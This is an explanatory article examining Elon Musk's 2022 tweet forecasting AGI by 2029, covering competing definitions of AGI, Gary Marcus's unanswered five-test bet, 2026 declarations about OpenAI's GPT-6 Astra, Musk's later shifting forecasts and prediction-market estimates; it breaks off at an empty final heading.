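# Elon Musk's May 2022 tweet expecting AGI by 2029

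## What did Musk say, and what would make it true?

On 30 May 2022 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted, "2029 feels like a pivotal year. I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI ..." He also hoped there would be people on Mars. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI whose abilities are as broad and flexible as a person's. Researchers have never agreed on a test for it.

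Musk was replying to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, and was then in the middle of an on-and-off deal to buy the company. Twitter users were already arguing over whether AGI was imminent, VentureBeat (2022) reported the next day. ChatGPT would not be released for another six months, and the systems drawing attention were GPT-3, which writes text, and DALL-E 2, which makes pictures. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) called the forecast perhaps Musk's most ridiculous yet and doubted that any serious person in the field, investors aside, would endorse it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI hype, replied within a day with a definition of AGI, five tests and an offer to bet.

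Musk gave a year but no probability, and little else that anyone could score. People who forecast professionally or for money usually start by setting resolution criteria, which are rules for what counts, by what date, and who judges. Musk didn't fully specify any of these.

### What "AGI" means

The term "AGI" started with a small group of researchers who thought, during AI's downturn in the 1990s, that the field had stopped aiming high enough. According to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, one of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls that people took anyone who talked about building real thinking machines for a "nutcase". Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, traces the current usage to Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who coined it in connection with a book that Goertzel was putting together.

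"General" originally meant the opposite of "narrow". A chess engine is narrow because it can beat every human at chess but do nothing else. A system's breadth is separate from its ability, as Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now confuse the two and use "AGI" to mean a machine that outdoes humans, which the pioneers would have called superintelligence.

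Whether Musk was right depends largely on what he meant by AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. If Musk meant breadth alone, his forecast came true the year after the tweet. Joscha Bach's standard for AGI is a system that has read far less than a human and still learns and reasons better. Today's models are trained on most of the internet, so by that standard the forecast is still open and may well fail.

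The definitions that companies and test-makers use fall between those two. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI has also spoken of AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, so the charter's threshold can move without any change in the AI. "Smarter" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

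In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks for AI, instead defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not this one, for instance if it did most paid desk work very well but needed far more training than a human to learn it.

The closest thing to a graded scale comes from a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The team divided general intelligence into ten cognitive domains, following a well-tested psychological model of human abilities, and gave existing AI systems an overall score. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%, far short of a well-educated adult. That model is more than a year old, but even with a newer model's score, someone would have to decide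 whether Musk meant 100%, 90%, or something else.

### The date, the probability and the judge

"By then" could mean that AGI would exist when 2029 begins or before it ends. Counting from early December 2026, the first reading leaves about 25 months and the second about 37. Marcus varied the wording in his reply, writing in one letter of AGI "by 2029", of what AI could not do "in 2029", and of getting there "before the end of the decade".

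"Have" is also ambiguous. It could include a company's unreleased model, or only a model that the public can use.

Musk's phrase "I'd be surprised" literally describes how he would feel, so it could be true even if AGI doesn't appear by 2029. Nearly everyone has read it as a forecast with a high probability, which seems fair, but the phrase doesn't specify how high. Some people would be surprised by an event with a one-in-three chance, and others only by something much rarer. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, paraphrased Musk as saying that AGI "would most likely be here by 2029", which could mean any probability comfortably above one half.

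The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, quantifies the effect of this vagueness. It is the square of the difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Here are two possible readings of Musk's sentence, each with an illustrative percentage that he did not state.

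| Probability of AGI by the deadline | Score if AGI arrives | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The 80% forecast receives a quarter of the 60% forecast's penalty if AGI arrives and almost twice its penalty if AGI does not. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is 0.04p + 0.64(1 − p) for the 80% forecast and 0.16p + 0.36(1 − p) for the 60% forecast. These are equal at p = 0.7, so the 80% forecast has the lower expected penalty only when p is above 0.7.

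Because Musk gave no number, anyone can supply one after the fact. An admirer can read the tweet as 80% if AGI turns up and as 60% if it does not, and so award Musk 0.04 or 0.36. A critic can do the reverse and award 0.16 or 0.64. Both would be scoring the same sentence against the same event. (A stated probability would not have settled everything, since a good forecaster's 80% predictions should still fail one time in five. It would have allowed a fair comparison with other people who forecast the same thing.)

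Finally, Musk didn't say who would judge whether AGI had arrived. This matters because people may not agree. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, who is also OpenAI's co-founder, said that the company had at first imagined a point in time that everyone would agree on, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all."

### Two declarations in September 2026

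The interview coincided with a real case, OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model can operate ordinary software through the screen, much as a person does. On a call with reporters, Brockman left others to decide whether Astra was AGI, then gave his own view: "I do think we're there" (Reece, 2026, *Reaching AGI*). He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

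Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the claim without hedging, writing on X, "AGI has arrived." It was his third such declaration, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. His September post did not mention that standard, and nobody had shown that Astra could meet it.

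Musk's forecast came true more than two years before 2029 began if we accept Huang's claim that AGI has arrived, but there are good reasons not to rely on his word alone. OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang was also replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had just called its Texas location "the birthplace of AGI". Huang may still be right, but Musk's forecast named no judge, so a prominent claim from a supplier can easily be treated as settling the question.

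OpenAI's own leaders said different things about AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said in the same conversation that it was "sort of" here, or close, according to Information Age.

The most systematic reply came on 10 September, in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society, which has its own conference and journal, has been at this question for longer than most. It observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. (The Next Web has it that Brockman was using OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans". Even if so, that phrase comes with no test.)

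The society then compared Astra's results with the many tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation; the Lovelace test, in which a system must originate something its designers cannot explain; the coffee test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and an employment test. A newer list of ten tasks comes from Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, who treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

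The society had no direct results for many of these proposals. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test it could point only to evidence from earlier GPT models, and it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. The scores that did exist were very uneven, so they can be cited both for and against calling Astra AGI. Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

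The society also raised the problem of which system to credit for a result. Within days of the two declarations, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, an internal model stronger than Astra generated the proposed proof, and Astra formalised it (rewrote it in a language that a computer can check) and verified it. The society counted this as relevant evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it is weaker evidence about Astra, the system the claim was about.

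The launch gave the most prominence to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, urged caution about it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and carry out a plan. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize ran Astra in two setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. In the second setup, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the score rose to 99.9%.

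The second result impressed the testers, who had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people, even in games it could solve. In that setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a top score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games are closed and predictable in ways that the real world is not. It also holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, where Astra fell well short in September.

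Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI institute, doubts that better tests will ever close the gap. Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. Walsh also expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. That standard is much stricter than eight tasks out of ten, because failing a single trivial task is enough to keep a system from counting as AGI. Much of the disagreement about Astra seems to be about how many such failures to allow.

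Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers to look at economic consequences. Halperin argues that if investors expected AI to raise economic growth sharply, real interest rates should rise too, by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Growth of 10% would therefore mean real rates near 10%. Roytburg reports that real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, and that Astra's release barely moved them. One advantage of this measure is that neither Musk nor anyone selling chips gets to define it. But it reflects what investors expect AI to do to the economy, and a machine could be as capable as a person for some time before that showed up in growth.

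## What bet did Gary Marcus offer, and why was it never made?

Gary Marcus tried to make Musk's forecast testable by offering him a $100,000 bet. He made the offer at the end of an open letter to Musk, published on 31 May 2022, the day after the tweet. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and wrote *Rebooting AI* with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university.

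### The open letter

Before setting out the terms of the bet, Marcus gave Musk four reasons for doubt, starting with Musk's record of predicting dates. In 2015 Musk had said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and he had said much the same every year since. That record is a good reason to discount Musk's dates, but it is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

Marcus's main technical argument was about rare cases. AI systems learn from examples, which are plentiful for common situations and scarce for unusual ones. A system can therefore look nearly finished in everyday use and still fail when something odd happens. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla driving itself in "summon" mode had crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Marcus argued that people cope better because they have many ways of reasoning from incomplete information. He did not think the problem was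 unsolvable, but he knew of no robust solution and expected that the field would have to rely less on deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data.

He also thought Musk underestimated how broad intelligence is. Deep learning was good at recognising objects, in Marcus's view, but much weaker at planning, reading and common sense. In only seven years, researchers might have to invent new tools for those abilities, make them work together and get them out of the lab. A household robot would be especially hard because every home is different and has its own hazards, whereas engineers build roads much the same way from town to town.

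The remaining worry was that nobody had a good method for building complex cognitive systems. Programmers can usually trace an error in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but nobody understands deep learning systems well enough to do that. Developers instead collect more data, add layers and retrain, and often create one problem while solving another. Marcus pointed Musk to the logbook where Facebook's researchers had recorded their troubles training a language model called OPT.

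Marcus was arguing that AGI by 2029 was unlikely, given the methods of 2022. He wrote only that seven years "might well not be enough" and, like Musk, gave no probability. His willingness to bet, apparently at even stakes, implies only that he thought he was more likely than not to win.

Marcus's fifth point was that "AGI" was too vague to bet on. He took it to mean a flexible, general intelligence whose resourcefulness and reliability are "comparable to (or beyond)" a human's. Shane Legg of DeepMind said he was happy with that definition. But people could still argue for years about what counts as "comparable", so Marcus added practical tests.

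### The five tests

Marcus adapted the tests from something that he and Davis had just written for a person working with Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and the site scores them. He phrased each one as a thing that AI would not be able to do in 2029, and ordered them from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise:

1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them.
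2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters and motivations, going beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, working from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries does not count.
5. Take arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature and formalise them, so that a computer can check every step.

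Musk would win if AI passed at least three, no matter who built it. Marcus would win if AI passed only one or two, because, he wrote, people couldn't very well say they had "nailed the general part" of artificial general intelligence.

### The stake and the silence

Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, soon matched Marcus's $100,000, and other experts brought the total to $500,000 within days. According to Wadhwa and Marcus, Ben Goertzel tweeted that passing the tests would be real progress. The organisers of the World Summit AI conference offered to host a debate.

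Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested placing the bet on Long Bets, a site for public wagers whose winnings go to charity. According to VentureBeat, Long Bets co-founder Kevin Kelly promised Marcus all the help he might need. Kelly proposed listing the bet beside an older one with the same deadline, between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

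Kurzweil had bet that a computer would pass Turing's imitation game, usually called the Turing test, by the end of 2029, and Kapor that none would. Turing never specified how long the conversation should last or how skilled the judges should be, so the two men had to agree on their own rules, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out. Each bettor fills one seat on a committee, and the two members choose a third. The committee then picks three judges and three human contestants. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the humans for two hours, making 24 hours of interviews in all. To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four contestants from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the humans. The rules also include a procedure for changing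 them. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass in time.

Marcus and Musk never drew up rules like these, because Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus argued in Fortune that his silence was revealing. They wrote that half a million dollars was "chump change" to perhaps the richest person in the world, and that Musk should back his forecast if he believed it and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". The Next Web called Musk the "Chicken Executive Officer" and said it was virtually impossible to imagine that he had not heard of the offer.

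Musk's tweet may well have been a hunch, but his silence is weak evidence of that, because he might have ignored the letter even if he was confident. Wadhwa and Marcus held the small stake against him, but it also gave him little reason to respond. Suppose Musk thought he had an 80% chance of winning at even stakes of $500,000. His expected gain would have been 0.8 × $500,000 − 0.2 × $500,000 = $300,000, which is trivial to someone that rich. For that, he would have had to negotiate terms with a public critic and then give that critic seven years of publicity.

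Marcus told VentureBeat that he wasn't surprised that Musk hadn't replied. In 2024 Musk made a much bolder forecast and also ignored a larger bet. Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken that one either in Musk's place. If Musk ignores such offers regardless of what he has forecast, we can't judge from his silence how confident he was in any particular forecast. But he did pass up an easy chance to say what he meant by AGI.

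He might also have believed the forecast and disliked the terms.

### What the terms left open

Marcus had asked Musk to get in touch "so we can agree to the ground rules", so it is fair to read the terms as a draft. But people still use the five tests to judge Musk's forecast, and the gaps in the draft affect that judgment.

The most serious gap is that the letter names no judge. It also sets no thresholds. "Reliably" could allow one wrong answer in ten about a novel, or one in a thousand. A "competent" cook could be someone who feeds a family or someone who can hold a restaurant job. "Arbitrary" proofs could mean typical ones, or every proof anyone might pick, however obscure.

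Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, found further problems in June 2022. Several objected that human programmers don't consistently write 10,000 lines without a bug, certainly not without testing. The difficulty of the programming task also depends heavily on whether the description is a single sentence or a list of five hundred requirements, and whether the AI may ask questions. Published proofs often contain mistakes or leave out steps, so an AI that had to formalise any of them would sometimes have to work out what the mathematician should have written, which takes mathematical insight.

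One reader doubted that half of all people could pass three of the tests. Another replied that most intelligent adults could manage the film and the novel, and that plenty of people can cook. By that count, an ordinary adult passes exactly three if home cooking qualifies. If the cooking must be good enough for a restaurant, most adults would fail the overall test, which is meant to detect human-like general intelligence. Someone also defended the proof test by comparing it to multiplying ten-digit numbers, arguing that people are bad at this but a machine that can do each small step should be able to do the whole calculation.

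Depending on how strictly a judge reads the wording, Musk could lose the bet even if AGI had arrived, or win it even if it hadn't. On the strictest reading of "bug-free" and "arbitrary", even an AI as good as the best human experts would fail the code and proof tests. Musk would then need the cooking test, and could lose because there was no good robot, even if AI matched people at all desk work. On a loose reading, he could win with a system that understands films and novels and formalises routine proofs, but can't do many other things that people can.

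In June 2024 Marcus amended the letter to require AI to pass the three tests "with a single system", because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". The terms that The Next Web reprinted on 3 June 2022 do not include this requirement. Marcus called it a clarification, and the original letter gives him some support. He required three passes because one or two would not show generality, and three specialised programs from three companies wouldn't show it either.

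Still, the 2022 wording required only that "AI" do these things, so Musk could have won with one company's film-watching model, another's coding agent and a third's proof formaliser. The single-system rule excludes such combinations, so it can only make the bet harder for him to win. Adding the rule broke no agreement, since Musk had never accepted the bet, but anyone who scores the forecast by the five tests should say which version they are using.

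They should also say what they count as one system. A single product may pass requests between several models, and a single model may run inside different software for coding and for mathematics. Marcus later accepted a looser standard in his bet with Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* ruled out only "completely separate systems", allowed some tailoring to each task, and left the decision to a panel of judges.

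### How outsiders filled the gaps

By late June 2022 a Metaculus user, Matthew Barnett, had turned all five tests into forecasting questions. Barnett's rules for the cooking test, which appear in Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, set numerical thresholds where Marcus used adjectives. Before 1 January 2030, someone must publicly demonstrate a robot that can cook in at least three kitchens that were not part of its training. It must prepare at least twenty dishes from an ordinary cookbook, each with three or more ingredients and more work than microwaving. It may take up to a week to learn where things are and how to use them. It must take no more than 130% of a professional cook's average time to finish meals, and fail on no more than 1% of dishes. Metaculus staff decide whether a robot has met these conditions.

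Even these rules leave the staff some discretion, because twenty dishes are too few to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A robot that ruined one dish in twenty on average would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of cooking twenty without a failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, the staff would need to see about 300 dishes without a failure.

Manifold is a prediction market where users bet, mostly with play money, and the price serves as a probability. Its markets on the novel, code and proof tests each specify that the market's creator will judge the outcome, "not Gary Marcus".

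The creator of Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* will choose a book published after a model's training, give the model the full text and ask it questions. Alexander had suggested a similar restriction in Astral Codex Ten, since language models could already discuss famous novels by drawing on what people had written about them. His example was LaMDA, a Google model that had talked about *Les Misérables*. One of his readers noticed that LaMDA seemed to be describing the musical. LaMDA said Fantine was trapped and unjustly mistreated by her factory supervisor, but in the book, the supervisor dismisses her with fifty francs and Fantine accepts the decision as just.

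Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* dismisses the phrase "bug-free" as silly and untestable. It instead allows the AI's code to have as many bugs as a human's and to use libraries as often as human programmers do. The AI must handle typical projects, such as a website, but may fail at highly specialised ones. Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof* reduces "arbitrary" to at least 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post in 2029 on arXiv, a public archive of research papers. The AI must also translate the theorem's statement and stay true to the original proof.

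These rules are easier to meet than Marcus's code and proof tests taken literally, but they are closer to what a skilled person can do. Manifold's creators and Barnett set the deadline at the end of 2029, the later possible reading.

Alexander concluded from Metaculus's June 2022 forecasts that Musk would probably win the bet if he accepted it. He added that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking Musk's place. The table gives later probabilities and the month each site displayed them.

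| Test | Metaculus | Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 99% (December 2024) | |
| Novel | 99% (January 2025) | 96% (April 2025) |
| Cooking | 27% (October 2024) | 24% (September 2025) |
| Code | 88% (October 2024), 95% (November 2025) | 80% (July 2025) |
| Proofs | 83% (October 2024), 90% (January 2025) | 70% (September 2024) |
| More than two of the five | 96% (January 2025) | |

Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* had 402 forecasters, and Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* had 296. The 95% for code came from 237 people, on a question Metaculus displayed beside a related one, LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working programs* (2023). Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* had only 128 forecasters, and they disagreed more than their median suggests. At some point between late 2024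 and November 2025, the median was 85% but the mean was 75.5%, so some of them must have given much lower probabilities.

Metaculus displayed a 96% chance that AI would pass more than two tests on *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. That is compatible with the forecast of only 27% for cooking, because if AI is almost certain to pass the film and novel tests, Musk needs just one of the other three. With the October 2024 figures, and treating the three results as independent, the chance that AI fails all of them is 0.73 × 0.12 × 0.17, or about 1.5%. The results are probably not independent, since a slowdown in AI would hurt all three, so a somewhat higher chance of failure makes sense.

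That 96% is the forecasters' probability for what Metaculus would decide, not the probability that Marcus would have had to pay. The question's title is about whether more than two achievements will "come to pass", without specifying a single system. In June 2024, Marcus (2024) still stood by his prediction that there would be no AGI by 2029, on his own criteria.

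## How have Musk's forecasts, and other people's, moved since 2022?

Musk has made public forecasts about AI at least ten times since the tweet. He has changed both the dates and what he expects AI to do by then, so readers can easily mistake a new claim for a new date on an old one. The last column of the table shows where each forecast stood on 5 December 2026.

| When | What Musk expected of AI | By when | Date passed? |
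|---|---|---|---|
| 30 May 2022 | AGI (the tweet) | 2029 | No |
| 12 July 2023 | "Digital superintelligence" | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | No |
| 14 July 2023 | AGI | 2029, give or take a year | No |
| November 2023 | A novel as good as J.K. Rowling's, new physics or new technology | November 2026 | Yes |
| March 2024 | Smarter than any single human | 2025 | Yes |
| March 2024 | Smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | No |
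| 8 April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | Yes |
| 2025 | "Digital superintelligence" | End of 2026 | In 26 days |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | Perhaps the end of 2026 | In 26 days |
| By mid-2026 | AGI | End of 2026 | In 26 days |
| July 2026 | Smarter than all humans combined | About 2031 | No |
| 31 August 2026 | Superhuman at "anything digital" | End of 2027 | No |
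| September 2026 | Beats "all fields" | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | No |

### What Musk meant each time

Musk repeated the tweet's date in July 2023, at the online launch of his AI company, xAI. According to a summary in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, he thought Ray Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029 was "pretty accurate, give or take a year". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out* (2023) and CTech both reported his forecast as AGI by 2029, without the one-year margin.

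Some later articles that mention an earlier Musk forecast for 2029 seem to mean this one, not the tweet. Cheddar's *AI intelligence will be smarter than some humans within a year*, from April 2024, dates the forecast to "last year". The same month, Morris (2024) wrote in Fortune's *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* that Musk had not expected "full" AGI until 2029. That wording makes 2029 the earliest date Musk expected, when he had given it as the latest.

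Two days before the xAI event, Musk made another forecast that is even easier to confuse with the tweet. He told two members of Congress that he "would be surprised" if digital superintelligence did not exist in roughly five or six years. Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years* quotes his definition, "smarter than any human, at anything", which is a much higher standard than being as broad and flexible as an ordinary person.

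Musk has not used a consistent definition of AGI either. At the xAI event he said nothing counts as AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question, and he talked about gravity and dark matter. (The Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 might qualify, though it is mathematics.) Four months later, according to Sato (2023) in The Verge, Musk said the definition mattered and predicted that in less than three years AI would be able to match J.K. Rowling as a novelist, make discoveries in physics "or invent new technology". That deadline has just passed. Because of the "or", one modest invention by an AI would make the forecast true, but a reader who expected a novel as good as Rowling's could call it false.

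In April 2024 Musk gave a third version of his forecast, saying that AGI would probably arrive the next year, or within two years, "if you define AGI as smarter than the smartest human" (HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla's Musk*, 2024). This definition makes AGI nearly the same as the superintelligence he had described nine months earlier. By mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed the end of 2026 as Musk's date for AGI and called it the most aggressive public claim.

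Jessica Taylor's yearly review of forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions*, grades Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025 as "mostly false", and adds that AI's uneven abilities make the claim hard to judge. Even a clear miss would not refute the tweet, because AI could fail to outthink every human by 2025 and still match an ordinary one by 2029.

If Musk's August 2026 forecast is right and AI is superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, his 2022 tweet will have come true on most definitions of AGI. The exceptions are definitions that also require physical skill, which the forecast explicitly leaves out.

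### Marcus's million-dollar offers

Marcus responded to the April 2024 forecast much as he had to the tweet, offering to bet Musk $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor and the chief executive of ingk.com, offered to raise the stake to $10 million, and Marcus relayed the offer in another open letter to Musk, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's representatives about the bet and got no reply. On a prediction market that one of Marcus's readers set up, 93% of participants thought Musk would not accept.

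This bet was far more favourable to Marcus than the 2022 offer, and he would very probably have won it. Under the 2022 terms, Musk would still win if AI failed two of the five tests. In 2024, as Marcus read Musk's claim, he and Hankejh needed only one piece of intellectual work that the very best humans could do and AI could not. He thought there were probably hundreds, perhaps millions. His examples included Pulitzer-calibre books, Nobel-calibre discoveries and legal briefs without invented cases. He also listed cleaning unfamiliar houses and riding a mountain bike through a forest, which are not obviously intellectual work.

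On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn’t require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". He was replying to Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026). Marcus again offered $1 million, and Musk again did not respond.

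In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) accused Musk of "quietly" pushing the date back from 2025 to 2027. Marcus called this Musk's usual method and blamed journalists for printing each forecast without checking the previous ones.

The forecasts since 2024 mostly support Marcus. The August 2026 forecast came nearly 29 months after the April 2024 one, and its deadline was 24 months later. The wording also changed, from "smarter than any one human" to superhuman at "anything digital". But Marcus took the first phrase to mean able to do any intellectual work that any human can, and on that reading the two claims are close enough to compare.

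Musk's forecast about all humans combined is easier to compare over time because its target stayed the same. In March 2024 he posted that "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined" (FOX 35 Orlando, *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*). In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*). The forecast date had moved from 2029 to about 2031, so the event was still about five years away.

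Over a longer period, Musk's forecast has moved earlier. In July 2023 he expected AI smarter than any human at anything by 2028 or 2029, and his current date is 2027. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, describes his timeline as one that "keeps shrinking". Mehta starts from 2017, when Musk expected AI to outperform humans at everything around 2030 to 2040, and the description fits up to 2024 but not after that. Mehta writes that Musk "moved the date forward again" in January 2026, when he said AI could be smarter than any human by the end of that year, but this was a year later than the date he gave in 2024, the end of 2025.

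Musk openly allowed for a delay in at least one of his forecasts. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence might come that year, and "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure." The "for sure" is harder to defend, though the forecast doesn't expire until 31 December 2026. His posts in August and September 2026 give later dates, which suggests that he no longer expects it to come true.

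Marcus thinks Musk makes these forecasts to raise his companies' share prices. Morris made a milder point in 2024, that Musk's forecasts are often premature when he has something to sell, and that he was then seeking billions from investors for xAI. Musk did become much bolder after founding xAI in 2023, but according to The Decoder, he had already said in 2020 that AI could be vastly smarter than humans as early as 2025. Many forecasters with nothing to sell also moved their dates earlier after 2022, so a financial motive isn't needed to explain Musk's shift in 2023 and 2024, even if he had one.

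Since the tweet, Musk has either repeated 2029 as his date for AGI or given an earlier one, except in July 2023, when he allowed an extra year.

### People on Mars

In the other half of the tweet, Musk only hoped that people would be on Mars by 2029, and that looks much less likely to come true. He originally said SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024. Morris reported that by April of that year the tentative date was 2029. Nobody has gone yet. Earth and Mars line up for a practical journey only about every 26 months, so a crew landing in 2029 would have to leave around the start of that year.

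### What other forecasters expected in 2022

When Musk tweeted, 2029 was an early date for AGI, but he was not the only one to predict it. The best-documented sceptics took part in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately on shorter-run questions, and 89 experts. They debated in teams and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

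Hadshar and the institute reported that the superforecasters' median probability of AGI by 2030 was 1%. The experts gave 3%, and the five who specialised in the subject gave 9%. Strictly, these are probabilities that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. The question therefore had a named judge, unlike Musk's tweet, but forecasters were partly predicting one man's opinion. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, a 1% forecast will get a Brier score of (0.01 − 1)² = 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1.

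The tournament also asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria. It would have to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. The median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The superforecasters gave about a 5% chance of it happening before 2035.

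Metaculus users were far more optimistic on the same day. They put even odds on a "weakly general" AI by 2028 and on a fully general one by 2040. The fully general system must pass a similar Turing test, score at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions and pass a coding test. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, according to the rules on Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The superforecasters' date was 20 years later, even though the system they were forecasting didn't need robotic skills.

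One team in the tournament attributed its disagreements to how much weight people gave to the previous year or two. Those who extrapolated from the latest models expected AGI within about a decade. The others pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

The forecasts also depended on how AGI was defined. In the tournament, the median probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050 was about 21%. In a survey after the tournament, which defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or had changed the world as profoundly, superforecasters gave a median of only 13% by 2070.

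### What they expect now

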